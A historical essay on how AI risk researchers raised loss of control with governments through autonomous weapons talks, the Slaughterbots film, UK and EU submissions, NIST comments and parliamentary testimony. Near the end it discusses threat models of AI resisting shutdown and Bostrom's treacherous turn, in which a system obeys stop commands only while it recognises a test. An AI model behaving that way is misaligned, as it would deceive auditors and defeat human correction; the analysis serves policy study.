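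## Autonomous weapons as a way to raise loss of control

When Aguirre asked the White House to support an international agreement on autonomous weapons, governments were already discussing one. A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty under which states restrict or prohibit particular weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its members agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, and met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017.

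Researchers who raised loss of control in London or Washington first had to persuade officials that it was a real subject. In Geneva it was on the agenda, and diplomats had a treaty to which they could add a ban on autonomous weapons. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, counted 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate of April 2015, 18 of which expressed interest in "meaningful human control" over weapons. The Russian delegation affirmed for the first time the "unacceptability of losing control" of the weapons. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and wanted a ban, but Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, also found wide agreement that control mattered, though no consensus on how to secure it.

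Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek had already linked weapons to superintelligence in a Huffington Post article, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, and gave weapons that choose their own targets as a near-term example. A version for a British newspaper ended by naming CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI.

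### Russell in Geneva

Russell came to autonomous weapons through arms control. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) recalls that Human Rights Watch wrote to him in February 2013 to ask for his support against "killer robots". By then he had spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty. This counts against the idea that he took up the issue as cover for raising superintelligence risk.

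At the April 2015 meeting, his job was to clear up confusion about the word "autonomy", judge whether the weapons were feasible, and weigh their pros and cons. He explains autonomy by comparing the weapon to a chess program. People write the program and press "start", but the program chooses the moves and soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. Similarly, an autonomous weapon acts on what its camera records, which its operator does not know at launch. Autonomy in this sense requires neither self-awareness nor evil intent.

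Campaigners, including 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, had been saying that autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away, but Russell's robotics colleagues said 18 months at most. Russell argues that all the components existed by 2015, and that a weapon is easier to design than a self-driving car because armies can accept one that works 80% of the time.

In discussing the pros and cons, he appealed to governments' self-interest because he doubted that moral arguments would sway those that distrusted one another's morals. A weapon without a human operator can be very small. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, could kill a person at close range, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. Since none needs a supervisor, someone could launch them all at once, which would make them a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

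Russell seems to have said very little in the talk about AI in the long term. Mark Gubrud, a campaigner who attended, reported in The New Atlantis (2015) that Russell criticised the discussion for looking only at near-term weapons, then asked whether, "given long-term concerns about the controllability of artificial intelligence", people should begin by arming it. Neither Wareham's summary of the talk nor Russell's own account seven years later includes this remark.

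According to Gubrud, the Chinese delegation raised superintelligence at the UN more directly than Russell did. In the opening debate, before Russell spoke, it noted his and Hawking's warnings about out-of-control "superintelligent" AI. Wareham's summary of the Chinese statement mentions "cold-blooded killing" and the strategic balance but not superintelligence, so the claim rests on Gubrud's account alone.

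Russell's talks to researchers were about a different danger. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, an undated set of slides, he describes the problem as AI that is "incredibly good" at achieving something other than what people really want. He also makes the point, which Soares quoted to the White House, that a capable system will prefer to survive and acquire resources. If the system has the wrong goal, he writes, this leads to "obvious problems for humanity". He treats "armies of robots" as a misconception and argues that an internet connection is more than enough for a machine to affect humanity, since people do so with words.

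Another slide covers misuse, in which a "nefarious subgroup" has an AI that shares its aims. Russell notes that synthetic biology and nuclear fission pose the same problem. By his classification, most of what he told the diplomats was about misuse, since a million quadcopters that kill whomever their owner chooses are working as intended. A diplomat who remembered only the quadcopters might conclude that AI is dangerous when somebody arms it, which is the misconception Russell warned researchers about.

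His request also changed, but it became stronger. He had told researchers that the goal was "not to stop AI research", and he wanted the field to work on the problem of control as part of its ordinary research. He asked the diplomats to prohibit a class of weapons. Of the other safety researchers discussed so far, only Aguirre had asked officials for anything as restrictive, and his request concerned the same weapons.

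### The open letter

The talk made Russell popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans and British. He decided that the campaign needed more than slide presentations. In July 2015 he and others launched an open letter at an international AI conference. Russell says that 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 others signed it.

The signatories said that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". They argued that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, because they need no costly or rare materials. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They also gave a professional reason, that most AI researchers did not want others to tarnish the field and provoke a public backlash.

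The letter does not mention superintelligence, which probably helped it attract so many names. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both CSER and FLI, signed it. So did Barbara Grosz, a former president of AAAI, the society that told the White House a year later that most AI researchers doubted Bostrom's picture of superintelligence. Signers did not have to take a position on superintelligence, so the thousands of signatures are not evidence of concern about it.

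The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an objection to the letter the next day. CNAS (2015) argued that designers could reduce civilian casualties by restricting autonomous weapons to attacking military hardware, provided that states first agreed on a definition of such weapons.

### Slaughterbots and flying landmines

Two years later Russell turned to fiction. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said that a very senior US Defense Department official, citing his experts, had assured him "with a straight face" that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell concluded that the campaigners were failing to get their point across. He wrote a one-page outline for a short film, a production company developed the script, and FLI paid for it.

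The film *Slaughterbots*, which lasts just under eight minutes, premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017 and soon had millions of views. In it, the head of a fictional arms company demonstrates on stage a tiny drone that recognises faces, dodges, and blasts open a mannequin's skull. Unidentified attackers then use the drones against the US Congress and university students in several countries. The drones were computer-generated, but many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real.

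Russell and FLI used vivid imagery, which Bostrom had avoided with the White House. But the film shows no misaligned machine, because the drones do what their owners want. Russell explained the film's point to Crowder by comparing the drones with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software repeats the work. He said that once people hand over the ability to kill, "you can have as much death as you want".

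Russell was trying to turn officials' attention away from a story about machines taking over and towards a weapon that people would use on one another. This reversed the usual approach, which uses a present problem to lead listeners towards superintelligence. Russell was pleased that stills from the film gradually replaced pictures of Terminators in news coverage.

Even with the film, Russell faced the objection that autonomous weapons were science fiction. According to Russell, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing them when they could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. That forecast was wrong within three years. A Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu, an armed drone, earlier that year, and a UN report later found that Kargus had autonomously "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

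Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped shape US policy on these weapons and had shared the 2015 panel with Russell, also called the film "very much science fiction" in IEEE Spectrum in 2017. He objected to its leaps of logic, including the ideas that militaries would build tiny drones to kill individuals and that terrorists would quickly get them. The Kargu is not a counterexample, because it is the size of a dinner plate and nobody has used it for mass killing of the kind in the film.

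At the end of the November meeting, the governments agreed to continue talks. They also agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. Russell told Crowder that the odds of a ban within ten years were less than even. FLI made a second film ahead of the 2021 talks, according to *Future of Life Institute* (2021), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

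Wooldridge used the plainer image of "flying landmines" when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017. He appeared with Bostrom and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, and together they answered the first eight questions in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. A landmine has no intelligence, so nobody would confuse it with Skynet. Peers also already knew that a landmine kills without anyone deciding at that moment who will die.

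Comparing autonomous weapons to landmines conveys the danger of leaving a lethal decision to a device, but not what happens as the device becomes more capable. The comparison also draws attention to indiscriminate killing. Russell came to think that campaigners had made a strategic mistake by stressing accidental targets, because this diverted attention from how the weapons would change warfare. American and British delegates could also reply that automation makes targeting more accurate.

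### Meaningful human control

The phrase the letter's signatories used had become common at the UN through Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons regulation. At the first CCW meeting, in May 2014, Article 36 suggested that delegates concentrate on human control over individual attacks, as its *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* describes. The organisation's managing partner, Richard Moyes, explained the idea to MPs in May 2016 and gave three cases, which the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records.

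1. A person picks out one object, and the weapon strikes it. Human control is fairly clear.
2. A person specifies a type of object within a certain area, and the weapon strikes objects of that type there. The person still has some control, but it is less specific.
3. The weapon carries a broad list of target types and operates over a wide area for a long time. The commander who launched it can no longer predict where it will apply force.

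Somebody chooses to launch the weapon in all three cases, so a rule requiring "human control" could permit every one of them. Moyes wanted states to settle how much control is enough. The factors he listed included the weapon's reliability and predictability, what the commander knows about the area, and whether anyone is accountable afterwards. He called the phrase a "political policy device" to get governments to discuss the threshold. In 2015 the French delegation had called the phrase "too vague", the Indian delegation had said that its doubts had deepened, and the Americans preferred to talk about human judgment.

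The MPs made the connection with loss of control themselves. Before Moyes spoke, Jim Dowd had asked an earlier panel whether hostility to autonomous weapons reflected a wider fear that people were creating something they might not be able to control. Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, replied that regulation and testing could put such fears aside, and cited the low accident rates of driverless cars on trial in California. His answer treated a question about control as one about product safety, which Bostrom's driverless-car example suggests is easy to do.

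Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, gave evidence alongside Moyes. The committee's chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked Moyes about the claim by Hawking and others that AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Moyes replied that he had "no idea" how general intelligence would develop and that weapons were in many respects "quite a separate issue". Blackwood answered that the principles were the same.

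Tania Mathias, another member of the committee, asked whether autonomous weapons might have advantages, such as less collateral damage. Cotton-Barratt suggested taking a long-term view. He said that whether to let machines decide to take lives "may be a natural bright line", and that it might be better to stop there even if crossing it looked beneficial in the short term, though he was not sure. His reasoning seems to be that a complete ban is easy to recognise, whereas once machines make some lethal decisions, each extension looks small. When her colleague Chris Green asked about autonomy in general, Cotton-Barratt applied the idea behind Article 36's phrase to all AI, suggesting that a human should be "meaningfully in the loop" whenever a decision was important enough.

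Moyes also accepted a connection between weapons and other present uses of AI. In *Ensuring meaningful human control* (2016), Article 36 argued that how people and machines share life-and-death decisions would shape society's whole relationship with AI, and it wanted the government to review its weapons policy in that light. But Moyes would not extend the connection to general intelligence. He supported new law on autonomous weapons, so complacency about them cannot explain his answer.

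### Where the comparison breaks down

With both autonomous weapons and superintelligence, people hand over decisions that they may not be able to take back in time. Both also involve speed. Gubrud compared armed systems to the trading programs behind the "flash crash" of 2010, which interacted faster than people could intervene and briefly wiped almost a tenth off the Dow Jones index. The market recovered most of its loss, but two nuclear powers might not recover from a "flash war". Scharre, who did not support a ban, shared this worry and said a "human fuse" was needed. Both technologies are also unpredictable, which officials noticed without prompting from safety researchers. At the 2015 meeting, the Irish delegation asked whether a weapon might learn something with unintended consequences, and whether the learning was itself dangerous.

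Autonomous weapons have no reason to resist correction, so the remedies that work for them differ from those that work for a superintelligent system. Russell told Crowder that kill switches and geographical limits on drones would be useful, although people can defeat any computer security measure. In the superintelligence argument, the system itself would try to defeat the kill switch. An official could therefore understand the argument about weapons without understanding why a machine might prevent people from switching it off.

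In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, Aguirre made a different argument, that rival powers could practise agreeing on which decisions machines may make and enforcing the agreement. This argument does not depend on the two technologies being alike. A critic in the comments replied that the aim should be to prepare for responsible development of AGI, and that a weapons ban was the wrong way to practise for it. The critic also thought that states could cooperate more easily on civilian AI or internet connectivity. Aguirre answered that agreement on matters of little military importance would prove little.

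Others concerned about AI doubted that the campaign deserved their effort. Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, urged effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways of doing good, to stay out of it. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* mentions the complaint that the film distracted people from the real risk, self-improving AI, and concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to become an existential risk, though autonomous weapons could contribute to one.

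If the weapons talks were a test, they went poorly at first. Russell describes them as stalled after the 2021 round, with the United States and Russia blocking any discussion of a binding treaty. In late 2019, he had met at Tegmark's house with a small group that included opponents of a ban to look for a compromise. They considered prohibiting only weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload, following the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams.

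Such a rule would prohibit the swarms in *Slaughterbots* and let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought it better than nothing but far from ideal, because states would in effect accept that machines can decide whom to kill. Cotton-Barratt had suggested to MPs that this was a line not to cross.

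## Submissions on national risk, standards and regulation, 2017 to 2022

In 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI and five co-authors wrote a report for diplomats about human extinction, a year after he had discussed autonomous weapons with MPs. Over the next five years, governments asked for advice on planning for national disasters and on regulating AI. Researchers wrote openly about existential risk when asked about disasters, but the same people or their close colleagues wrote mostly about accidents, robustness and general-purpose systems when asked about regulation. Some submissions to the US standards body were exceptions.

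### Extinction in risk planning

Finland's foreign ministry paid for the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which Cotton-Barratt worked on. The report defined superintelligence as "a system that can outperform humans at all relevant intelligence tasks" and discussed it beside nuclear war, extreme climate change and engineered pandemics. It quoted the dates from Müller and Bostrom's survey, but warned that the sample was small and subject to selection bias, and that opinions are unreliable. Bostrom had not included these warnings when he cited the same survey to the White House.

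The six authors warned that superintelligence might upset the balance of power or help people build other dangerous technologies. They also warned that it might do grave harm by accident, because it could be too opaque and powerful for people to ensure that it behaved well. They did not explain why a machine might resist correction, which in Bostrom's argument makes such an accident hard to undo.

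Their three recommendations were rules for research on artificially cooling the planet, international exercises for engineered pandemics, and more diplomatic attention to existential risk in general. None was specifically about AI. They had collected 107 proposals and narrowed them to 17, then six, then three. In doing so, they dropped ideas that mainly concerned one research community, which may have excluded technical work on AI safety. A proposal to increase research funding for all existential risks reached the last six, but they removed it after workshop feedback.

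The Global Priorities Project wrote that efforts to increase awareness are very difficult to "take back", and it cautioned against approaches that might alienate researchers and technologists. Despite these concerns about framing, it named superintelligence in a document for governments.

In 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk planning asked what people understood by "extreme risk". Avin, Sundaram and colleagues answered for CSER in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*. They used Bostrom's definition of existential risk word for word and distinguished it from global catastrophic risk, which many papers define as the loss of at least 10% of humanity. They were much less specific about AI, and did not mention AGI, alignment or loss of control. They recommended arms control for military AI, especially where it might affect nuclear forces, and investment in regulation and auditing so that the public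 could hold developers to account. They named nuclear and biological weapons, climate change and pandemics as plausible causes of global catastrophe, but listed AI only as a possible underlying driver of extreme risk.

Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther wrote *Future Proof* (2021) for ministers who were about to set budgets after the Covid-19 pandemic. Toby Ord was a philosopher at FHI, and the other two ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The report included Ord's estimate, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. In the book, Ord also put the risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten, more than all the other sources combined, but the AI chapter of *Future Proof* omits this estimate. A minister could reasonably have concluded that pandemics, which come first in the report, worried Ord most.

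Researchers from CSER, OpenAI and FHI contributed the AI chapter. They sorted the dangers into three groups.

- Misuse risks come from people using AI unethically, for example to make fake videos for political disruption.
- Accident risks come from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.
- Structural risks come from AI changing political and economic incentives, for example by concentrating power in a few companies or states.

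All three groups cover AI that existed in 2021, and the contributors said that even this AI could contribute to extreme risks. They also wrote that hundreds of scientists had given a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, that there was no reason to expect progress to stop there, and that a human-level AI without human values would be an extreme risk. They cited no survey, but the date matches Müller and Bostrom's, which had 170 respondents. The chapter clearly includes the idea of superintelligence, though it does not use the word.

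The contributors made five requests:

1. Government capacity to track AI progress, at £600,000 a year.
2. A scheme to bring AI experts into government, at £1.5 million a year.
3. A commitment to keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons.
4. Stress-testing of computer and AI systems throughout their lives, at £200,000 a year.
5. A new Ministry of Defence definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

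The last request was meant to make officials think about less advanced machines. The ministry counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which Ord and colleagues thought amounted to almost human-level intelligence. No system then in development would have qualified. The request most relevant to superintelligence was in their research budget, which included £35 million a year of free computing power, partly for alignment research.

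In July 2021 the Cabinet Office asked for advice on a national resilience strategy. Officials had written that it might not be practicable to plan for "statistically unlikely" existential risks. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, CSER's response, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) called this position untenable. They pointed out that space agencies plan for asteroid strikes, although Ord put the chance of a large one in the next century at perhaps one in a million. They also cited a model in which the chance of nuclear war may be as high as 1.17% a year, or almost 60% over a lifetime of about 78 years.

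Maas and colleagues included "unaligned artificial general intelligence" in a list of things that could cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They had taken the surrounding definitions almost unchanged from CSER's evidence to the Lords, which has no such list. One likely reason for the addition is that, five days before CSER replied in September, the government had published a National AI Strategy promising to take "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. CSER quoted this promise with approval. Even so, the submission gives no probability for AI. CSER asked for outside audits, bounties for people who find safety flaws, shared records of AI incidents, and better monitoring of AI research.

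### The EU expert group's paragraph on long-term concerns

The European Commission's expert group had to agree on a single text. Its members included Jaan Tallinn of CSER and FLI and the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. The group published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019.

The draft listed "critical concerns" about AI, ending with a paragraph on possible longer-term concerns. The main text gave three examples: conscious AI, artificial moral agents, and AGI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. The members placed all three in the very distant future, but recommended regular assessments because nobody could estimate how large the effects might be.

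The final version kept the paragraph and the recommendation but moved the examples to a footnote. It added superintelligence to the list, which made the text more explicit in one respect. It also added that some people considered these to be examples of long-term concerns, while many others thought them unrealistic. An official who read only the main text would have learned that some unspecified long-term concerns deserved regular review.

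Metzinger described the negotiations in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day of publication. He and a colleague had spent months drawing up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. These included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, any AI that people can no longer understand and control. According to Metzinger, the chairman asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and members from industry then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". He called the result lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague, and complained that it ignored long-term risks, but he also called it the best in the world on its subject.

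Metzinger was a disappointed participant, and his article gives only his side. The December draft already used the milder label "critical concerns", so any dispute over "red lines" must have started before the draft was published. His long-term worry also differed from Bostrom's, since he was especially concerned that people might create machines able to suffer. But his account shows how a ban on uncontrollable AI could be dropped without anyone having to refute the argument for it.

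### Accidents and robustness in replies to the Commission

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper proposing legal requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, and in April 2021 it proposed the law that became the AI Act. Both dealt with the safety of products on the European market. AI safety researchers already had suitable terms for discussing this, from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and later work at DeepMind.

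Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner set out this vocabulary for American policymakers in "AI Accidents" (2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They divided failures into three kinds. A failure of robustness occurs when unusual inputs make a system malfunction. A failure of specification occurs when the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. A failure of assurance occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Specification corresponds to the part of the superintelligence argument about goals, and assurance to the part about control, but neither kind of failure requires a machine cleverer than its operators. Arnold and Toner recommended shared records of incidents, safety research, standards and testing, as one might after a series of industrial accidents.

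Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, used "safety" to mean that a system works as it should and does no accidental harm, and "security" to mean protection against outside attacks and malicious use. They wanted the Commission to treat a system as robust only if it dealt adequately with errors and attacks in practice, however carefully it had been designed. They asked for records of incidents, including "reward hacking", which Bostrom had presented to the White House as a research topic. Loss of control appears once, as "advanced systems that are difficult to understand and control", in a long list that also includes addictive apps and badly paid work.

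The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI at Oxford, replied with *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The word "superintelligent" appears only in a footnote, in the title of the policy paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn that the centre cited in support of flexible regulation. The centre also asked for special robustness requirements where many AI systems interact quickly, giving the 2010 flash crash as its example.

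One of the Oxford centre's objections was close to Bostrom's reasoning about existential risk. The Commission planned to classify a use of AI as high-risk if significant risks were "likely to arise". The centre replied that this neglected catastrophes, which are usually unlikely, and that officials should consider a harm's severity as well as its probability. Suppose one use of AI kills ten people every year, while another has a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 100,000. Both cause ten expected deaths a year, but an official who asks only whether harm is likely would regulate only the first. The centre's own example was AI in a nuclear power plant. Considering both severity and probability would also lead an official to take a small chance of extinction seriously, although the centre didn't extend its argument that far.

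*Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021) was the most direct attempt to put AI safety researchers' vocabulary into European law. It proposed adding that robustness may be furthered by "measures to ensure specification, assurance and alignment", on the grounds that these terms are used in the technical literature. If the Commission had accepted the addition, "alignment" would have entered EU law as one aspect of robustness, with no reference to superintelligence.

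The Cambridge researchers described themselves differently from one submission to the next. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published the 2020 response on its website, but its signatories named three universities and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which they called a leading centre in AI ethics. In August 2021 they did name CSER to the Commission and said that they studied the long-term effects of AI on society. In CSER's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, they again introduced themselves by naming Cambridge and the Leverhulme Centre. They may have thought that the words "existential risk" would put off regulators, but if so, they were not consistent about avoiding them.

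### General-purpose systems and the US standards body

The Commission's approach depended on what people would use a system for. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that this worked badly for systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which other companies could adapt for legal or medical decisions. It was unclear whether the developer or the company adapting the system had to meet the requirements, and each might leave it to the other.

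In Brussels, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mainly argued that the EU's AI Act should anticipate future risks. According to *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, a reader's notes on FLI's August 2021 position paper, FLI asked the Commission to account for "full (and future) risks" and gave GPT-3's tendency to associate Muslims with violence as an example of an existing one. FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) begins with general-purpose systems and then covers nine other subjects, including manipulation and whistleblowers. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022) quotes FLI's argument that the Act should cover such systems by default because software can spread to new areas much faster than the EU can pass new laws.

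A campaigner who worried only about discrimination could support all of these proposals, and so could someone who expected AGI, which would be the extreme case of a general-purpose system. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained the connection between general-purpose systems and AGI in its *Response to the request for Information*. It proposed that NIST measure a system's "generality" on a scale from narrow to general AI, because more general systems would behave in unexpected ways and need more testing. It also said that systems designed to improve themselves repeatedly must face strict controls.

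FLI told NIST to plan for "catastrophic or even existential risks to society". It warned that a powerful misaligned system might "endanger the sustainability of human life", and cited Russell's book and a paper on existential safety co-written by Andrew Critch. It also quoted the White House budget office, which had told federal agencies that an AI's pursuit of its goals might diverge from what people intended. US government guidance therefore already included the core of the specification problem, and FLI could present its warning as an extension of official policy.

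Six researchers at UC Berkeley (2021), two of them from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, answered the same request. They asked NIST to include "global catastrophic risks", which they defined partly by an academic threshold of "millions of fatalities or trillions of dollars of economic loss". That threshold is far below extinction, so readers could accept the category, which covers superintelligence, without believing in superintelligence. Their near-term example was correlated failures. If hospitals, banks and power companies all build on one AI model, a flaw in it can affect them all at once. For the long term, they wrote that advanced systems might become harder to control as they became more capable. Anthony Barrett, one of the six, said on an online effective altruism forum that his work on the framework focused on AI safety and catastrophic risks, so he described his aims to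 his peers as he had to the government.

The Oxford centre also became more explicit. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Submission to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, which commented on NIST's first full draft, asked for more emphasis on catastrophic risks to society and for a guiding principle called "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions". Its references link to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and Russell's *Human Compatible*. Two years earlier, the centre had cited Bostrom to the Commission only on the need for flexible rules.

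NIST was writing voluntary guidance about risk in general and had asked respondents to name the greatest challenges. The Commission was drafting law, and respondents had to fit their suggestions into its articles. Extinction would have had no obvious place in, for example, an article on accuracy and cybersecurity.

### One researcher, three documents

Jess Whittlestone of CSER was one of several contributors to three of the 2021 documents within four months. Matthijs Maas, Haydn Belfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on two of them.

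| Date in 2021 | Document | Reader | Advanced AI | Main AI requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | AI chapter in Ord and colleagues | UK ministers | Human-level AI without human values is an extreme risk | Monitoring, experts, stress tests, no AI in nuclear command |
| 10 August | Clarke and colleagues | European Commission | Increasingly general-purpose systems | Alignment as part of robustness, red-teaming, incident database |
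| 27 September | Maas and colleagues | UK Cabinet Office | Unaligned AGI is an existential risk | Audits, red-teaming, incident sharing, monitoring |

Whittlestone probably still believed in August in the risk described in June and September. The intended readers and the questions asked explain the differences better than a change of mind, although the co-authors also differed. The requests changed much less than the descriptions of AI. In both August and September the Cambridge researchers asked for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and for records of incidents. They took many of these ideas from a 2020 paper on how developers can prove their claims about safety, which several of them had helped to write. Officials in London and Brussels received similar advice, but the researchers gave extinction as a reason only in London.

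In 2022, some of the people who had described extreme risks to planners also described them in an inquiry about regulation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* summarises evidence that Whittlestone, who had moved to the centre, co-wrote for a Commons committee. The authors said that the UK could lead the world in managing "extreme risks from AI" and that reducing them might require regulation across sectors as AI became more capable.

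### Rewriting a loss-of-control claim as a requirement

The Cambridge researchers turned worries about control into proposed rules. In 2020 Belfield and colleagues asked the Commission to consider requirements that would stop a system from operating "if inputs or outputs fall outside a predefined 'safe' range". They said that checking for errors and fixing them afterwards was not enough. In 2021 Clarke and colleagues proposed almost the same words, but only as an example of what a developer's fail-safe plans "may include", so a developer could have ignored the measure. The article they were amending already used "may", so Clarke and colleagues were probably adapting to the Commission's wording.

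The 2020 submission listed grid management as a high-risk use. A researcher might illustrate the concern with an AI that schedules power stations and aims to keep costs down. Operators sometimes override it, which raises costs, so a sufficiently capable system would find ways to prevent overrides, and people might be unable to stop it.

A regulator can't test "sufficiently capable" or "unable to stop it", so the author has to name a product, an event and a limit. The requirement might read: *The system must hand control to human operators within two seconds if they press stop, or if any reading or instruction falls outside the documented safe range.*

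An auditor could then check several things.

- The developer has written down the safe range and justified it.
- False readings, such as an impossible grid frequency, trigger the handover.
- The stop command works within two seconds at busy and quiet times.
- The logs record every handover, including those that the developer would prefer not to report.
- Operators can run the grid by hand and do so in regular exercises.

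If the stop command works in all of 1,000 independent tests, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. This improves safety, and an official could enforce it without having an opinion about superintelligence.

The calculation assumes that the system behaves in use as it does in tests. That assumption fails in Bostrom's treacherous turn, where a system that recognises a test has a reason to obey the stop command until the test is over. A thousand successful tests would then be no evidence that the system would obey in use. The requirement also doesn't address the system's reason for avoiding the stop command, so an auditor could approve a system whose goal still gives it that reason.

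The safe range has a similar weakness, because engineers can set limits only on dangers they have thought of. A capable system might do harm through a series of instructions that are each within the limits, for example by running down every reserve a little at a time.

A developer that fails an audit can ordinarily fix the fault and apply again, but in the superintelligence argument there may be no second attempt. The Commission's proposed requirements applied when a company put a system on the market or into service for a listed use. A laboratory could train a much more capable system without offering it to any power company, and no auditor would have to examine it.

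## Oral testimony: what witnesses said when questioned

Witnesses at a hearing have to answer whatever the members ask, usually within a minute or two and often beside people who disagree, whereas people who submit written evidence choose what to cover. A witness who never mentions loss of control may have avoided the subject or may not have been asked about it. Transcripts help to distinguish these cases because they include the questions.

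### Bostrom and the Lords in 2014

Bostrom explained superintelligence to a parliamentary committee in July 2014, at a hearing on digital skills. According to UK Parliament's *Is the UK ready for the technologies of the future?* (2014), the peers wanted to know how ready the country was for new technology. Bostrom appeared alongside Michael Gleaves, from a supercomputing centre, and Kevin Baughan, from the government's innovation agency.

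The transcript from the House of Lords Select Committee on Digital Skills (2014) begins with a question from the chair, Baroness Morgan, about the next 5, 10 and 15 years. Bostrom expected more innovation of the familiar kind. Without being asked, he added that there were "even more profound issues" in the longer term, such as computers that match people in general intelligence. He didn't say why this might be dangerous. When Morgan asked how well policymakers understood the coming change, he replied, "To a very small extent".

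Later Lord Giddens, a sociologist, asked Bostrom to "quickly say a bit" about *Superintelligence*. Bostrom repeated the book's comparison between people and gorillas, and said machines that surpass people in general intelligence would be powerful for the same reason people are now. Giddens suggested that such machines were further off than the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted. Bostrom said nobody knew, and that people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates, with a "fair probability" of arrival by the middle of the century or at least by its end. He said their arrival would be the most important thing ever to have happened, "with enormous dangers", and that people would have to set up the initial conditions so that an intelligence explosion was "survivable".

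He told the peers that machines might surpass people and that people must prepare beforehand. He left out his reasons why an intelligent machine might have bad goals, and why it would gather resources and avoid shutdown. The peers took the answer in good humour. Morgan called the book summer reading, and Giddens joked that they would get it free online.

Giddens then asked about jobs, and Bostrom used the question to return to superintelligence. Faster progress in computing seemed good for people alive now, he said, because it helped the economy. But if one cared about humanity's very long-term future, it was "not at all clear" that faster progress was desirable, since it would bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. This was more radical than anything he told the White House two years later. However, when Lord Lucas asked each witness for one change that would improve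 Britain's digital competitiveness, Bostrom proposed a programme to recruit talented young people from abroad.

### Two panels, one question: the Commons in 2016

At the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's hearing on 24 May 2016, the chair, Nicola Blackwood, put much the same question to two panels (transcript, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, 2016). She quoted Elon Musk's comparison of developing AI to "summoning the demon" and noted that others thought general AI was decades away. She then asked Nick Jennings, who represented a Royal Society working group, where the field stood. He said that narrow AI was already routine and that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

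Jim Dowd asked how people could make sure that a system that learns and adapts is learning what they intended. Stephen Muggleton, representing AAAI, the AI society, said engineers needed testing methods that would find the exact point of failure so they could retrain the system. Jennings said engineers could prove certain things about software that stays the same, but nobody really knew how to do this in general for adaptive systems.

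Soon afterwards Graham Stringer apologised and asked "the 'Terminator' question". He wanted to know whether there was any danger, "even in the middle distance", of AI getting out of control as Skynet did, and if not, why not.

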